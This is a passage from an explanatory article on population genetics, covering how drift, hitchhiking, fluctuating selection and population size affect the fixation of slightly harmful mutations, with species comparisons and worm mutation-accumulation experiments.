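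In species that reproduce sexually, *recombination* reshuffles parents' genes in their offspring, so these effects are strongest between genes that lie close together. Messer and Petrov (2012), in *The McDonald-Kreitman Test and its Extensions under Frequent Adaptation*, simulated a chromosome of 10 million DNA letters, modelled on a fairly gene-rich part of the human genome, in 10,000 diploid individuals over a million generations. They counted how often mutations that reduced fitness by between 0.01% and 0.1% became fixed, and calculated the population size at which the fixation formula gives that rate.

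The Ne estimated from harmful fixations was always below the true population size of 10,000, and it depended on how harmful the mutations were. In a run where beneficial mutations accounted for 17% of the changes that became fixed at functional sites, one class of harmful mutation gave an Ne of about 8,500 and another about 5,500. Fixation probability depends exponentially on Ne, so for a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.05%, this difference changes the probability about 400-fold. Messer and Petrov found no scenario in which a single Ne fitted all four classes. The usual way of estimating Ne, from the amount of neutral variation, mostly gave higher values than the harmful fixations did, so it would understate how often harmful mutations become fixed.

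Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, replace the 1/N threshold with one based on time. In any population, one of today's individuals will eventually be the ancestor of everybody. Selection can remove a harmful mutation only if it acts before that ancestor is effectively determined. The threshold reduction in fitness is therefore roughly one divided by the number of generations this takes. With drift alone, that number is proportional to N, which gives the familiar rule. If beneficial mutations regularly sweep through the population, each sweep determines the ancestor, so the number is the average wait between sweeps.

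Larger populations produce beneficial mutations more often, so sweeps start more often and more harmful mutations can accumulate almost as if they were neutral. In a population of a million without recombination, where one birth in a billion brings a beneficial mutation with a 1% advantage, a sweep starts about every 50,000 generations. Harmful mutations that reduce fitness by up to about 0.002% then accumulate almost as if they were neutral, a threshold 40 times higher than drift alone would give. Doubling the population doubles this threshold as long as sweeps remain too rare to overlap. In still larger populations, several beneficial mutations compete at once, and the threshold hardly depends on population size.

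This reverses the usual expectation that large populations are protected from harmful mutations, but the damage is limited. Harmful mutations still make up a smaller fraction of fixed changes in larger populations. Good and Desai estimated that passengers would begin to slow adaptation in laboratory yeast only if harmful mutations arose at about ten times yeast's total mutation rate.

### Harmful at first, helpful later

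A harmful variant can also last long enough for a later change to make it useful. The green awning might put newcomers off until the owner of one green shop paints the door to match, and the combination then attracts them. Biologists call such a change a *fitness reversal*.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues designed their RNA simulations to detect such cases. Each molecule was 76 letters long, and its fitness depended on how stable its folded shapes were and how well they matched the target. They ran 100 populations at each of three mutation rates (0.01, 0.08 and 0.32 mutations per molecule per generation) for 5,000 generations, and a smaller set at 0.95 for about half as long. For each harmful mutation that reached at least 95% of a population, they followed the line of descent. At each step they changed the mutation back, kept all the later mutations, and compared the molecule's fitness with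 and without the harmful mutation.

An average of 9.8 initially harmful mutations became fixed per run at a rate of 0.08, and 15.2 at a rate of 0.32. The paper's detailed results attribute about 80% of these fixations to reversals, a higher share than the "more than half" in its abstract. Only about 25% of the mutations on the successful line of descent that never became fixed reversed. The populations at 0.32 collected more harmful mutations than those at lower rates but also ended with the highest average fitness, while fitness collapsed at 0.95.

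Drift cannot easily explain the results at 0.32. The harmful mutations that became fixed there initially reduced fitness by an average of 6.7%, and Kimura's formula gives a mutation of that size about a one in 10^31 chance of becoming fixed. Using the average somewhat overstates how unlikely fixation was, because the chance falls so steeply with increasing harm that the mildest mutations are far more likely to become fixed than the typical one.

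Reversals need a high mutation rate, so that a second change arrives before the first variant disappears. They also need variants whose effects depend strongly on each other, as in folded molecules. Cowperthwaite and colleagues knew of no direct observation of the whole process in nature, though in experiments on one virus, about 70% of recoveries from a harmful mutation came from a change elsewhere in the genome. Kimura showed in 1985 that two mutations that are harmful separately but neutral together can both become fixed fairly quickly, even in a large population.

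### Shocks that hit all carriers together

Selection can also vary over time. A larger body, for example, may help in most years but hurt in a drought. Ohta (1972), in *Fixation probability of a mutant influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity*, studied variants whose selection coefficient changes at random each generation. Their chance of fixation depends on Ne × s, as before, but also on how large the average s is compared with its variance.

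For example, if a variant lowers fitness by 0.1% on average in a diploid population with an Ne of 25,000, the exponent 4 × Ne × s is 100 under constant selection, and the variant has practically no chance of becoming fixed. If its fitness effect typically varies by about 6% in either direction each generation, the variant behaves as if the exponent were about 4, and becomes fixed about 7% as often as a neutral one. Fluctuations also weaken selection for helpful variants. They make a variant fully neutral in practice only if its average effect is already small, which Ohta put at less than about 0.1%.

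This applies to changes in the environment, which affect all carriers at once. Ohta also considered variation caused by each carrier's other genes. These effects are separate for each carrier, so they average out as the number of carriers grows, and Ohta found that they do little more than lower Ne somewhat.

*Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) explains the difference between individual luck and good or bad seasons by how each effect scales with the number of carriers. Individual luck changes that number by roughly its square root, so 100 carriers gain or lose about ten per generation and 10,000 gain or lose about 100. A bad season that reduces the number of carriers by 5% removes five from the group of 100 and 500 from the group of 10,000. Individual luck therefore has the larger effect only below about 400 carriers.

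A variant whose numbers can grow or shrink by a fixed percentage at a time needs only a few lucky seasons to go from rare to common, even in a very large population. The table, based on Danino and Shnerb's formulas, shows how many times in a million a single new copy takes over. It assumes shocks that raise or lower the variant's fitness by 10% and last about one generation.

| N | Neutral, no shocks | 0.1% worse, no shocks | Neutral on average, with shocks | 0.1% worse on average, with shocks |
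|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 637 | 264 |
| 100,000 | 10 | practically 0 | 401 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | practically 0 | 293 | 34 |

In the larger populations, the harmful variant with shocks is many times more likely to take over than a neutral variant without them. Selection still works against it, as the last two columns show, but a tenfold increase in population size cuts its chance only about threefold. Without shocks, raising the population from 10,000 to 100,000 divides the chance by about 10^39. No single value of Ne can reproduce the slow decline with shocks, because the usual formula always gives an exponential decline.

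The effect of a changing environment also depends on how fast it changes. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* describes two extremes. If the environment changes much faster than selection acts, a variant's good and bad periods average out. If it changes more slowly than a variant takes to spread, selection depends only on the current environment, and the variant's harmful effects in other environments accumulate almost as if they were neutral. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, found cases in which alternating between two environments gives a new variant a better chance of fixation than either one alone. In other models, according to *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* (2018), the changes can instead stabilise the mixture of types.

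### Telling the causes apart

When a variant that seemed disadvantageous has become fixed, the most informative test is to remove it from the winning genotypes, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether they do better or worse. Cowperthwaite and colleagues did this, and also compared the winning genotypes with the ancestor in which the variant first appeared. The other checks in the table follow from how each cause works.

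| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Drift in a small effective population | The winners do better without the variant and are less fit than their ancestor. Records show a past crash, or a few parents leaving most of the offspring. |
| Hitchhiking | The winners do better without the variant, but are at least as fit as their ancestor because of something else they carry. |
| Fitness reversal | The winners do worse without the variant, although it lowered fitness when it first appeared. |
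| Background selection | A single case shows nothing distinctive. Neutral variation is unusually low in the same part of the genome, and mildly harmful variants there become fixed more often than the head count predicts. |
| Shared shocks | The variant's fitness changes sign when measured at different times, and carriers in separate places gained and lost ground together. |

Cowperthwaite and colleagues thought that hitchhiking and reversals sometimes acted together in their simulations, so their count for each may be too low. If the change that made a variant useful came only after the variant had become fixed, it repaired some of the damage but did not help the variant spread.

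## Do species with small populations accumulate more harmful mutations?

If drift can fix slightly harmful variants, species that have long had small populations should carry more of them than those that have long had large ones. Biologists can test this by comparing the species' DNA, because most differences between two species' genomes are mutations that became fixed in one species or the other.

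### Ohta's theory, early and late

Under Kimura's neutral theory, neutral mutations become fixed at the same rate whatever the population size. In a haploid population of N individuals, N × μ neutral mutations arise per generation at a given site in the DNA, where μ is the mutation rate, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The rate of fixation is therefore N × μ × 1/N = μ. According to the theory, as described in *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017), most of the variation within a species is neutral because selection quickly removes strongly harmful mutations and helpful ones spread so fast that we rarely observe them spreading.

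Ohta's *nearly neutral theory* adds a large class of slightly harmful mutations, for which population size does not cancel out. They become fixed at the rate μ × S/(e^S − 1), which falls as the population grows. For example, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% is almost neutral in a population of 1,000 but hardly ever becomes fixed in one of 100,000. If many mutations are like this, proteins should change faster in species with small populations.

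The idea also helped explain why proteins seemed to change at a roughly constant rate per year, even though a mouse lineage goes through many more generations in a year than an elephant lineage and should acquire more mutations. Ohta pointed out that animals with short generations usually have large populations, so they would fix a smaller share of their mutations.

In Ohta's early model, once a slightly harmful mutation becomes fixed, the effects of new mutations are measured against the damaged gene. These mutations are again mostly harmful, in the same proportions as before, so beneficial mutations do not become more common, however many harmful changes the gene has accumulated.

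Later versions drop the reset. In them, each site in a gene has a fixed ranking of possible states, often called a stable *fitness landscape*, and a site that has changed to a worse state can mutate back, which is beneficial. The more damage a gene has accumulated, the more of its new mutations are beneficial. According to *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* (Latrille, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), Ohta considered such reverse mutations negligible.

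We can compare the two versions at a site with only two possible states and equal mutation rates in both directions. In the early version, changes occur at S/(e^S − 1) times the neutral rate. On a fixed landscape, the site in the long run spends a fraction 1/(1 + e^S) of its time in the worse state, and harmful changes and repairs together occur at 2S/(e^S − e^−S) times the neutral rate.

| S | Early version: rate of change relative to neutral | Fixed landscape: rate of change relative to neutral | Fixed landscape: share of sites in the worse state |
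|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 0.7% |

Smaller populations change faster in both versions, but on a fixed landscape, half of the changes are repairs once the population has stayed the same size for long enough. Suppose a population shrinks fivefold, so that S at many such sites drops from 5 to 1. In the early version, it accumulates harmful changes at the higher rate for as long as it stays small. On a fixed landscape, it accumulates extra harmful changes only until the share of sites in the worse state has risen from 0.7% to 27%, after which repairs are as frequent as harmful changes. If the population grows again, repairs outnumber harmful changes for a while.

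### Two ratios

Biologists use silent mutations, which swap one codon for a synonymous one, as a baseline for mutations that change the protein. To compare a gene in two species, they divide the number of protein-changing differences by the number of sites where such a change could occur, which gives dN. The same calculation for silent differences gives dS. If a gene has 15 protein-changing differences across 750 such sites and 25 silent differences across 250 silent sites, then dN is 0.02, dS is 0.1, and *dN/dS* is 0.2. If no helpful mutations became fixed, about a fifth of protein-changing mutations were effectively neutral.

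The ratio *πN/πS* is the equivalent measure within one species, where π is the average number of differences per site between two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population. When Ne falls, more slightly harmful mutations behave as if neutral. More of them reach fixation, which raises dN/dS, and more persist in the population, which raises πN/πS.

James, Lanfear and Eyre-Walker (2016), in *Molecular Evolutionary Consequences of Island Colonization*, explain why dN/dS is more ambiguous than πN/πS. A smaller Ne raises dN/dS by allowing more harmful mutations to become fixed, but it can also lower the ratio, because a small population produces fewer helpful mutations that could become fixed. Helpful mutations hardly affect πN/πS, because they pass through the population too quickly to contribute much to its variation at any one time. Lewin and Eyre-Walker point out a different problem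 with πN/πS. After a population crash or a selective sweep removes variation, harmful variants build up again sooner than neutral ones, so the ratio stays high for a while even if selection is working normally.

The expected size of the effect depends on how the harmfulness of mutations varies. Biologists often describe this variation with a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that can combine many tiny effects with a long tail of severe ones. If all mutations are harmful or neutral and their effects follow such a curve, dN/dS is proportional to Ne^−β, where β describes the curve's shape. James and colleagues estimated that β is below 0.5 in most species. With β = 0.5, a species with a tenth of another's Ne should have a dN/dS about 3.2 times as high. With β = 0.2, it should be only 1.6 times as high. Halving Ne raises the ratio by 41% in the first case and 15% in the second, differences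 that a small study could easily miss. The fairest tests therefore compare species whose effective population sizes differ greatly.

### Bacteria inside insects

Some bacteria live only inside the cells of insects, and the insects depend on them too. Few bacteria pass from a mother to her offspring, so the bacterial population goes through a bottleneck with each new host, and it has almost no chance to exchange genes with other bacteria. These partnerships have lasted for tens to hundreds of millions of years. Wernegreen (2011), in *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, compared two such groups, *Blochmannia* in ants and *Buchnera* in aphids, with related bacteria that do not need a host to reproduce, including *E. coli*.

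The species had diverged so long ago that many silent sites had changed more than once, which made dN/dS unreliable. Wernegreen instead divided amino acid changes into *radical* ones, where the new amino acid has a very different size or polarity, and *conservative* ones, where it is similar. Radical changes usually do more harm, so weaker selection should raise their share. The ratio of radical to conservative changes was higher in the insect bacteria for 66% to 79% of the genes shared by all the species, and the increase appeared in every functional category of gene.

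The breadth of the increase is the best evidence for drift, because it also affected genes for basic processes that every cell needs. Relaxed selection could explain an increase only in the genes that a bacterium no longer needs when it is sheltered inside an insect's cell, and that would happen whatever the population size. Wernegreen also simulated the effect of the insect bacteria's unusual DNA composition and found that it would lower the measured ratio, so it can't explain the increase. But the comparison can't separate the effect of small population size from that of the lack of gene exchange, which makes it easier for harmful mutations to hitchhike.

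### Apes and rodents

Humans and chimpanzees have an Ne of roughly 10,000 to 30,000, and their common ancestor had about 20,000. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* (Keightley, Lercher and Eyre-Walker, 2005) puts the house mouse at 450,000 to 810,000. The DNA next to a gene helps control when and how strongly a cell uses that gene. For 1,000 human genes, the study compared this DNA with the chimpanzee's and calculated its *constraint*, the proportion by which it had changed less than nearby DNA assumed to be neutral. The study then compared the results with those from a similar comparison of mice and rats.

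In the 2,000 letters before the start of a gene, constraint was 0.17 in the rodents and 0.002 in the apes, with a standard error of about 0.02 for each. The start of the first intron, a stretch inside the gene that the cell cuts out before making the protein, had almost the same values. Selection had apparently removed about a sixth of the mutations in these regions in rodents and none that the method could detect in apes. Keightley and colleagues estimated that humans and chimpanzees had each accumulated about 140,000 slightly harmful mutations that selection would have removed in rodents. Each one lowers fitness by less than about one part in 10,000.

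The researchers also tested whether errors in the chimpanzee sequence made the DNA look less conserved than it is. The error rate, estimated from sites that almost never change, was high enough to hide only about a tenth of the constraint. If rapid adaptation in apes had hidden the constraint, these regions should vary less among living people than neutral DNA does, but in 305 human genes they did not. The estimate of 140,000 assumes that a given mutation is equally harmful in an ape and in a mouse. If apes depend less on the exact sequence of this DNA, part of the difference is not due to population size.

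The proteins differ less. James and colleagues report that dN/dS is about 90% higher in primates than in rodents. The gamma formula gives that result if Ne differs about thirtyfold and β is about 0.2, which is within the range they consider normal.

### Islands, ponds and dry country

Island species have much less room than their mainland relatives, so comparing the two seems like a natural test. James and colleagues assembled 112 pairs of closely related island and mainland species or groups, 60 of them birds. On average, the island species' ranges covered 0.14% of the area of the mainland ones. dN/dS did not differ significantly between island and mainland species (p = 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 20% of the time). The share of variation within species that changes proteins also did not differ significantly in the 48 pairs where they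 could compare it (p = 0.54).

The result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the island species did not have much smaller effective populations. James and colleagues estimated Ne from silent variation, corrected for the mutation rate, and found that the island species averaged 69% of the mainland figure. Most of the shortfall came from recent arrivals with no silent variation, and without them there was no significant difference. With β = 0.5, an Ne of 69% should raise dN/dS by about 20%. The island species' ratio was about 13% higher, and the data were compatible with anything from no difference to 33% higher. James and colleagues calculated that they should have detected an island Ne below about half of the mainland one. It is more puzzling that species confined to a thousandth of the area kept so much of their effective population size, and they did not find a full explanation.

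Populations of a single species make a cleaner comparison, since they share nearly all their biology. In *Intra-species differences in population size shape life history and genome evolution*, Willemsen, Cui and colleagues (2020) estimated Ne for populations of the turquoise killifish, a small African fish that lives in pools that dry up every year. Ne was about 107,000 for a population in a dry region at the edge of the species' range, 339,000 for one in an intermediate area and 684,000 for one in a wetter area.

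To measure selection, Willemsen and colleagues calculated the share of differences from a related species that change a protein, then subtracted the corresponding share for variants within the population. Negative values mean that the population carries many protein-changing variants that seldom become fixed, as expected if they are slightly harmful. The median across genes was −0.17 in the dry population, −0.02 in the intermediate one and −0.01 in the wet one. Mutations likely to damage a protein were also more common in the dry population and had reached higher frequencies there. Fish from the driest areas have the shortest lifespans in captivity, and the researchers suggest that harmful variants in genes related to ageing contribute to this.

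With only three populations, any other difference at the dry site could explain its low score. Scores also don't fall steadily as Ne falls. The intermediate population has half the Ne of the wet one but nearly the same score, while the dry population has a third of the intermediate one's Ne and scores far below both.

For *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* (2022), Angst, Ameline and colleagues sequenced water fleas from 60 rock pools on islands off Finland. The pools hold about 300 litres on average. About a fifth of the populations die out every year, and around 90% of new ones start from a single animal. More isolated pools tended to have a higher πN/πS (correlation 0.36, p = 0.005). In a Swiss lake whose population never falls below an estimated ten million, selection against harmful variants was stronger than in the pools, and helpful mutations had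 become fixed at a higher rate.

The number of animals was again a poor predictor of silent variation. A pool's volume, a rough stand-in for that number, explained only about 6% of the differences, because a large pool may hold many descendants of one founder. Isolation mattered more, since immigrants bring in new variation. Some of the high ratios may also reflect recent founding events, after which πN/πS stays high for a while. Such events are still an effect of small numbers, but a high ratio after one doesn't show that the harmful variants will become fixed.

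### A hundred and twenty species

The broadest comparison covers 120 eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), from single-celled species to mammals. Lewin and Eyre-Walker estimated each species' long-term effective population size by dividing its genetic variation by a directly measured mutation rate. The estimates ranged from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*. Half of the mammals were below 61,000.

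Among the species for which they also had πN/πS, they at first found no significant relation between the ratio and Ne (p = 0.22), which accounted for about 2% of its variation. When they allowed asexual and sexual species to have different baselines, πN/πS fell as Ne rose (p = 0.003). The trend had been hidden because many of the asexual species are single-celled organisms with an enormous Ne, yet they have a higher πN/πS than sexual species of similar Ne. A likely reason for their higher ratio is that a sweep removes variation from the whole genome of an asexual species, but only from the region around the favoured gene in a sexual one.

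Ne and reproductive mode together explain 26% of the variation (R² = 0.26), so Ne alone explains less. Lewin and Eyre-Walker had expected a closer relation. They suggest that the mix of mildly and severely harmful mutations differs between species, and that some species have had more population crashes and selective sweeps than others. When the same silent variation is used to calculate both Ne and πN/πS, an error in measuring it also pushes the two in opposite directions, which can create or exaggerate a falling trend.

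Correcting for shared ancestry can change the result of a comparison between species. Biologists have proposed that small populations end up with larger genomes because selection can't remove slightly harmful extra DNA. In a simple comparison, Ne explained 53% of the variation in genome size among the species Lewin and Eyre-Walker had data for. But related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so 48 mammals don't provide 48 independent tests. After a correction for shared ancestry, Ne explained only 2% (p = 0.28). The estimated link between πN/πS and Ne already includes this correction.

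### A copying bias that looks like selection

Larger animals usually have smaller populations, so biologists often use body mass in place of Ne. In mammals, dN/dS tends to rise with body mass, as the theory predicts, but for years birds did not fit this pattern. Weber, Nabholz and colleagues (2014), in *Kr/Kc but not dN/dS correlates positively with body mass in birds*, found a correlation of −0.43 between dN/dS and body mass in 48 bird species, which would mean that selection was less effective in small birds with large populations. When they instead compared radical with conservative amino acid changes in the same genomes, the correlation with body mass was 0.50, in the direction the theory predicts.

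*GC-biased gene conversion* seems to be the reason. This is the same repair bias towards G and C that can make a codon look favoured. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA, and the cell repairs mismatches between the two copies. If one copy has G or C at a site and the other has A or T, slightly more than half of the eggs or sperm receive the G or C variant, so it spreads as though it raised fitness.

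Like selection, the bias is more effective in large populations, so it can reverse the expected pattern. Suppose that a change to G lowers fitness enough to give S = 1 in a small population, and that the copying bias favours the change with a strength of 2 on the same scale. The net effect is 1 in favour, and the change becomes fixed 1.58 times as often as a neutral one. In a population ten times as large, the net effect is 10, and the same harmful change becomes fixed ten times as often as a neutral one. A count of these changes would make the larger population look worse at removing harmful mutations.

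Bolívar, Guéguen and colleagues (2019), in *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory*, tested this with 7,986 genes from 47 birds. They sorted the changes by type, because GC-biased gene conversion doesn't affect changes between G and C or between A and T. The correlation between dN/dS and body mass was 0.08 for all changes together, but 0.57 for the unaffected changes alone. The affected changes gave weaker correlations than the unaffected ones, and in opposite directions, −0.33 for changes from G or C to A or T and 0.33 for the reverse. After a correction for ancestry, the correlation with body mass held, but those with lifespan and age at maturity weakened and were no longer statistically significant. The evidence from birds therefore supports the theory, but less firmly than the figure of 0.57 suggests.

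Some biologists have also mistaken biased gene conversion, a copying bias that favours G and C, for adaptation. The share of G and C ranges from about 30% to about 60% across regions of the human genome. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, recounts how some biologists took this variation for an adaptation to warm blood, because mammals and birds have it but fish and amphibians do not. Early data on human variation seemed to support this view, because G and C variants were more common than expected, as if selection favoured them. Biased gene conversion explains both patterns without requiring any benefit to the animal.

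### Beneficial mutations that repair old damage

Ohta's early version and the fixed landscape make different predictions about helpful mutations. If damaged genes can recover, some of the helpful mutations in a species today should simply restore what drift took away. Latrille and colleagues looked for these mutations in mammals. They compared 14,509 genes across 87 species to estimate how well each amino acid works at each position in each protein. An amino acid that nearly all mammals share at some position, for example, is probably close to the best one. They then turned to 28 populations from six groups, including humans, cattle, sheep and horses, which they had left out of the first step to keep the test independent.

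About 1% of possible protein-changing mutations would move a protein towards an amino acid that works better across mammals, but such mutations made up 10% to 13% of the changes that became fixed in the six groups. They became fixed 1.17 to 1.75 times as often as silent changes, as expected if they were mildly helpful. In 24 of the 28 populations, they made up 15% to 45% of all the beneficial mutations that Latrille and colleagues estimated to be present.

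In one gene, *SELE*, a mutation in an ancestor of monkeys and apes replaced the amino acid serine with proline, and a later mutation in the green monkey's lineage changed it back. Some of the other changes counted as repairs can't be traced to a particular earlier loss. The method also assumes that the best amino acid at each position has stayed the same throughout mammalian evolution. Where it has changed, the method may count a harmful change as a repair. Still, the high frequency of repairs fits a fixed fitness landscape much better than a fitness scale that resets with every fixation.

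Repairs also raise dN/dS, because each one changes the protein and so adds to dN. Latrille and colleagues calculated that the increase in these mammals is 9% to 12%. Some of the increase in dN/dS that biologists attribute to a failure to remove harmful mutations therefore comes from repairing them.

### The drift barrier

The mutation rate itself evolves. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection generally favours more accurate copying of DNA. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed that drift limits this improvement, and he called the limit the *drift barrier*. In slides from a talk, Lynch (2012) places the barrier where the advantage of a lower mutation rate falls below 1/(2Ne), the threshold for a diploid population.

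More accurate copying helps only indirectly, by sparing descendants harmful mutations. If one newborn in 1,000 acquires a harmful mutation in a species without recombination, a variant that halves this rate spares one newborn in 2,000 and so has an advantage of about 0.05%. In a population of 100, S is 0.05, and the variant does hardly better than a neutral one. In a population of 100,000, S is 50, and selection strongly favours it. Each further halving of the mutation rate gives a smaller advantage, until drift outweighs selection. Small populations reach that point sooner, so they should end up with higher mutation rates.

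James and Jain (2015), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, worked out how the barrier, the lowest attainable rate of harmful mutations, depends on population size in asexual organisms. If each harmful mutation is severe enough for selection to remove it (N × s well above 1), the barrier is roughly 1/N. If the mutations are so mild that they behave almost neutrally, avoiding them brings little benefit, so selection for accurate copying is weaker and the barrier is roughly 1/(s × N²). With N = 1,000 and s = 0.01%, that is about ten times higher than 1/N.

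Measured mutation rates tend to be lower in species with a larger Ne. Lewin and Eyre-Walker note that single-celled fungi and protists generally have rates more than ten times lower than those of multicellular species. They suggest this may also be because a single-celled organism copies its DNA only once per generation, while an animal's egg and sperm cells form after many rounds of copying. Researchers also calculate Ne by dividing genetic variation by the mutation rate, so any underestimate of the rate makes Ne look larger and produces a negative relation between the two even if none exists. The island species offer only a small independent check, because their Ne was similar to that of the mainland species and a drift barrier therefore gives little reason to expect different mutation rates. The rates did not differ overall, and in nuclear DNA the mainland rates were if anything higher,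 the opposite of what a drift barrier would suggest if mainland species had a larger Ne.

Lynch and others have extended the argument to other cellular machinery. Galtier cites evidence that how accurately cells cut and join the RNA copied from genes also fits a drift barrier. Attempts to explain genome size in the same way have had mixed results, as in the comparison of 120 species.

### How much of evolution is adaptive?

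In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), published fifty years after Kimura's paper, Kern and Hahn argued that genome data let biologists "firmly reject" the neutral theory's universality, because adaptive changes are everywhere, within and between species. They also thought that the original evidence had been weak. The Molecular Ecologist's *Is the neutral theory dead?* (2018) gives the example of Kimura's argument that proteins change too fast for selection to explain most of the changes. He relied on Haldane's estimate of how many deaths it takes for a population to replace one variant with another, and other biologists challenged that calculation almost immediately. In Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018), Hahn said the theory was convenient because it let researchers do without quantities that are hard to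 measure, such as the strength of selection.

Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that the neutral theory had never denied adaptation and had always included selection against harmful mutations. They argued that researchers should first work out what mutation, drift, harmful mutations and past changes in population size would produce together, and infer adaptation only from patterns that these don't explain.

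The two camps agree on much of the arithmetic but disagree about the quantities. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?*, a 2009 review of fruit fly research, reduces the disagreement to the share of new mutations that are harmful, the share of fixed differences between species that are advantageous, and how much selection on one gene alters neutral variation nearby. Fruit flies have a large Ne, so selection should be more visible in them than in apes. Galtier suspects that this partly explains which side researchers take, since those who study large vertebrates see more drift than those who study flies or microbes.

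Researchers usually estimate the adaptive share by comparing the two ratios from earlier in this section. Suppose a species has 20 protein-changing variants and 40 silent ones, and differs from its relative by 80 protein-changing and 100 silent changes. If only drift and selection against harmful mutations were acting, we would expect at most about 50 protein-changing changes alongside the 100 silent ones. The other 30, or 37.5% of the 80, count as adaptive. According to Galtier, these estimates range from nearly zero to about 90%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the genes and methods researchers chose.

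Slightly harmful mutations distort the estimate in both directions. Those still present in the population add to the 20 variants but add little to the 80 fixed changes, so they make adaptation look rarer than it is. But if the population used to be smaller, it fixed harmful mutations that selection would remove now, and these count as adaptive. Mutations that repair earlier damage also count as adaptive, although they don't adapt the species to anything new. Biased gene conversion can add other changes that only look adaptive.

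Galtier concludes that the comparisons have refuted the neutral theory's claim that most changes in proteins are neutral, but have also shown that drift matters a great deal in how proteins evolve. A high rate of adaptation would not remove the problem of harmful mutations either, because frequent sweeps lower Ne, as *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* points out.

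## Does the effect appear in controlled experiments?

Comparisons between species leave room for other explanations, because apes and mice differ in much more than population size. In a laboratory, researchers can start many populations from one ancestor, keep each at a chosen size, and measure how its fitness changes. Biologists have done this with worms, single-celled organisms, mice and self-copying computer programs.

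### Breeding with selection almost switched off

The standard design is the *mutation accumulation* experiment. Researchers start several lines from a single ancestor, or from a pair so inbred that they are almost identical. In every generation they choose one or two offspring from each line at random to be the next parents, so mildly harmful mutations are passed on about as often as neutral ones. Selection still removes mutations that kill their carriers or make them sterile. Each line collects its own mutations, and after enough generations the researchers compare the lines with the ancestor.

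Comparing descendants with their ancestor works only if the ancestor has not itself changed. In *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (2024), Chebib, Jonas and colleagues recount that early experiments with fruit flies suggested a loss of at least 1% of viability per generation, but other researchers doubted whether the control chromosomes had stayed the same. Worms survive freezing, so researchers can store the ancestor and thaw it years later. Worm experiments that used frozen ancestors found much smaller losses, around 0.1% per generation.

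Researchers usually estimate the average harm per mutation from how much the lines differ in fitness. Lines that each collect hundreds of tiny mutations lose about the same amount of fitness, whereas lines that collect an average of three large ones differ more, because some by chance get none and others get six. Dividing the variance among lines by the average loss gives the harm per mutation if all mutations are equally harmful. If they aren't, the estimate is too high, because the more harmful mutations add disproportionately to the variance. For example, if each line collects on average 100 mutations that lower fitness by 0.1% and three that lower it by 15%, the true average harm is about 0.5%, but the method gives about 12%.

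It is also hard to separate the effects of mutations that arose in the same line, since a fitness test measures them all at once. One way around this, described in *Direct inference of the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations*, is to cross two worm lines and breed new lines that carry different mixtures of their mutations.

### One worm, ten worms or a hundred

Most of these experiments use only the smallest possible population size, so they show what happens without selection but not how large a population must be for selection to work again. According to the grant summary for one project, published by Grantome, this is a major limitation of the field. In that project, Vaishali Katju's group kept 35 lines of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* at three population sizes for up to 409 generations. They bred each generation from a single worm in twenty lines, ten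 worms in ten lines, and a hundred worms in five lines.

At generations 100, 172, 300 and 409, the researchers measured *productivity*, the number of offspring a worm has over eight days, and *survivorship*, the share of young larvae that reach adulthood. They also measured both in the ancestor. By the end, productivity in the single-worm lines had fallen by 44% and survivorship by 12%. The lines of ten worms and of a hundred worms showed no significant decline in either.

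The group estimated that the average harmful mutation in the single-worm lines lowered productivity by 16.4% and survivorship by 11.8%. *C. elegans* hermaphrodites fertilise themselves, so the two copies of a gene in one worm are usually identical, and the effective population size (Ne) is about half the number of worms. *Evolution of a Higher Intracellular Oxidizing Environment in Caenorhabditis elegans* uses a threshold of 1/(4Ne) and concludes that in single-worm lines only mutations that lower fitness by more than 25% are exposed to selection. The table applies this threshold to the other population sizes for comparison with the 16.4% loss of productivity. It also uses the formula from the second section to show how often an average mutation should become fixed.

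| Worms per generation | Ne | Threshold, 1/(4Ne) | Fixation of a mutation with s = 16.4%, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5% | practically 0 |

The harm from an average mutation is below the threshold at which selection outweighs chance in a population of one worm, but more than three times that threshold in a population of ten. Ten worms were enough for selection to act against the mutations that did most of the damage because those mutations were so harmful.

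The figure for single worms is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a population in which a variant's share can change gradually. In a single-worm line, a worm with half the normal number of offspring still provides the next parent, so a mutation that affects only productivity escapes selection unless it causes sterility. These lines therefore show how much damage mutation does when selection is absent. The evidence that population size matters comes from comparing them with the larger lines.

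The lack of a significant decline at ten worms is also consistent with a small decline. About three average mutations would cause the 44% loss. If all harmful mutations were of average size, lines of ten worms would fix about an eighth as many and lose about 7%. An experiment with ten such lines could easily miss a loss of that size, particularly when the lines differ by chance in how many mutations they have.

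### Looking for hidden damage

The larger lines may have contained harmful mutations that had no effect under ordinary laboratory conditions. To check, researchers raised worms from the same lines in very salty conditions. The single-worm lines did even worse, with each mutation reducing productivity by an average of 22% and survivorship by 14%. The lines of ten and of a hundred worms were still indistinguishable from the ancestor.

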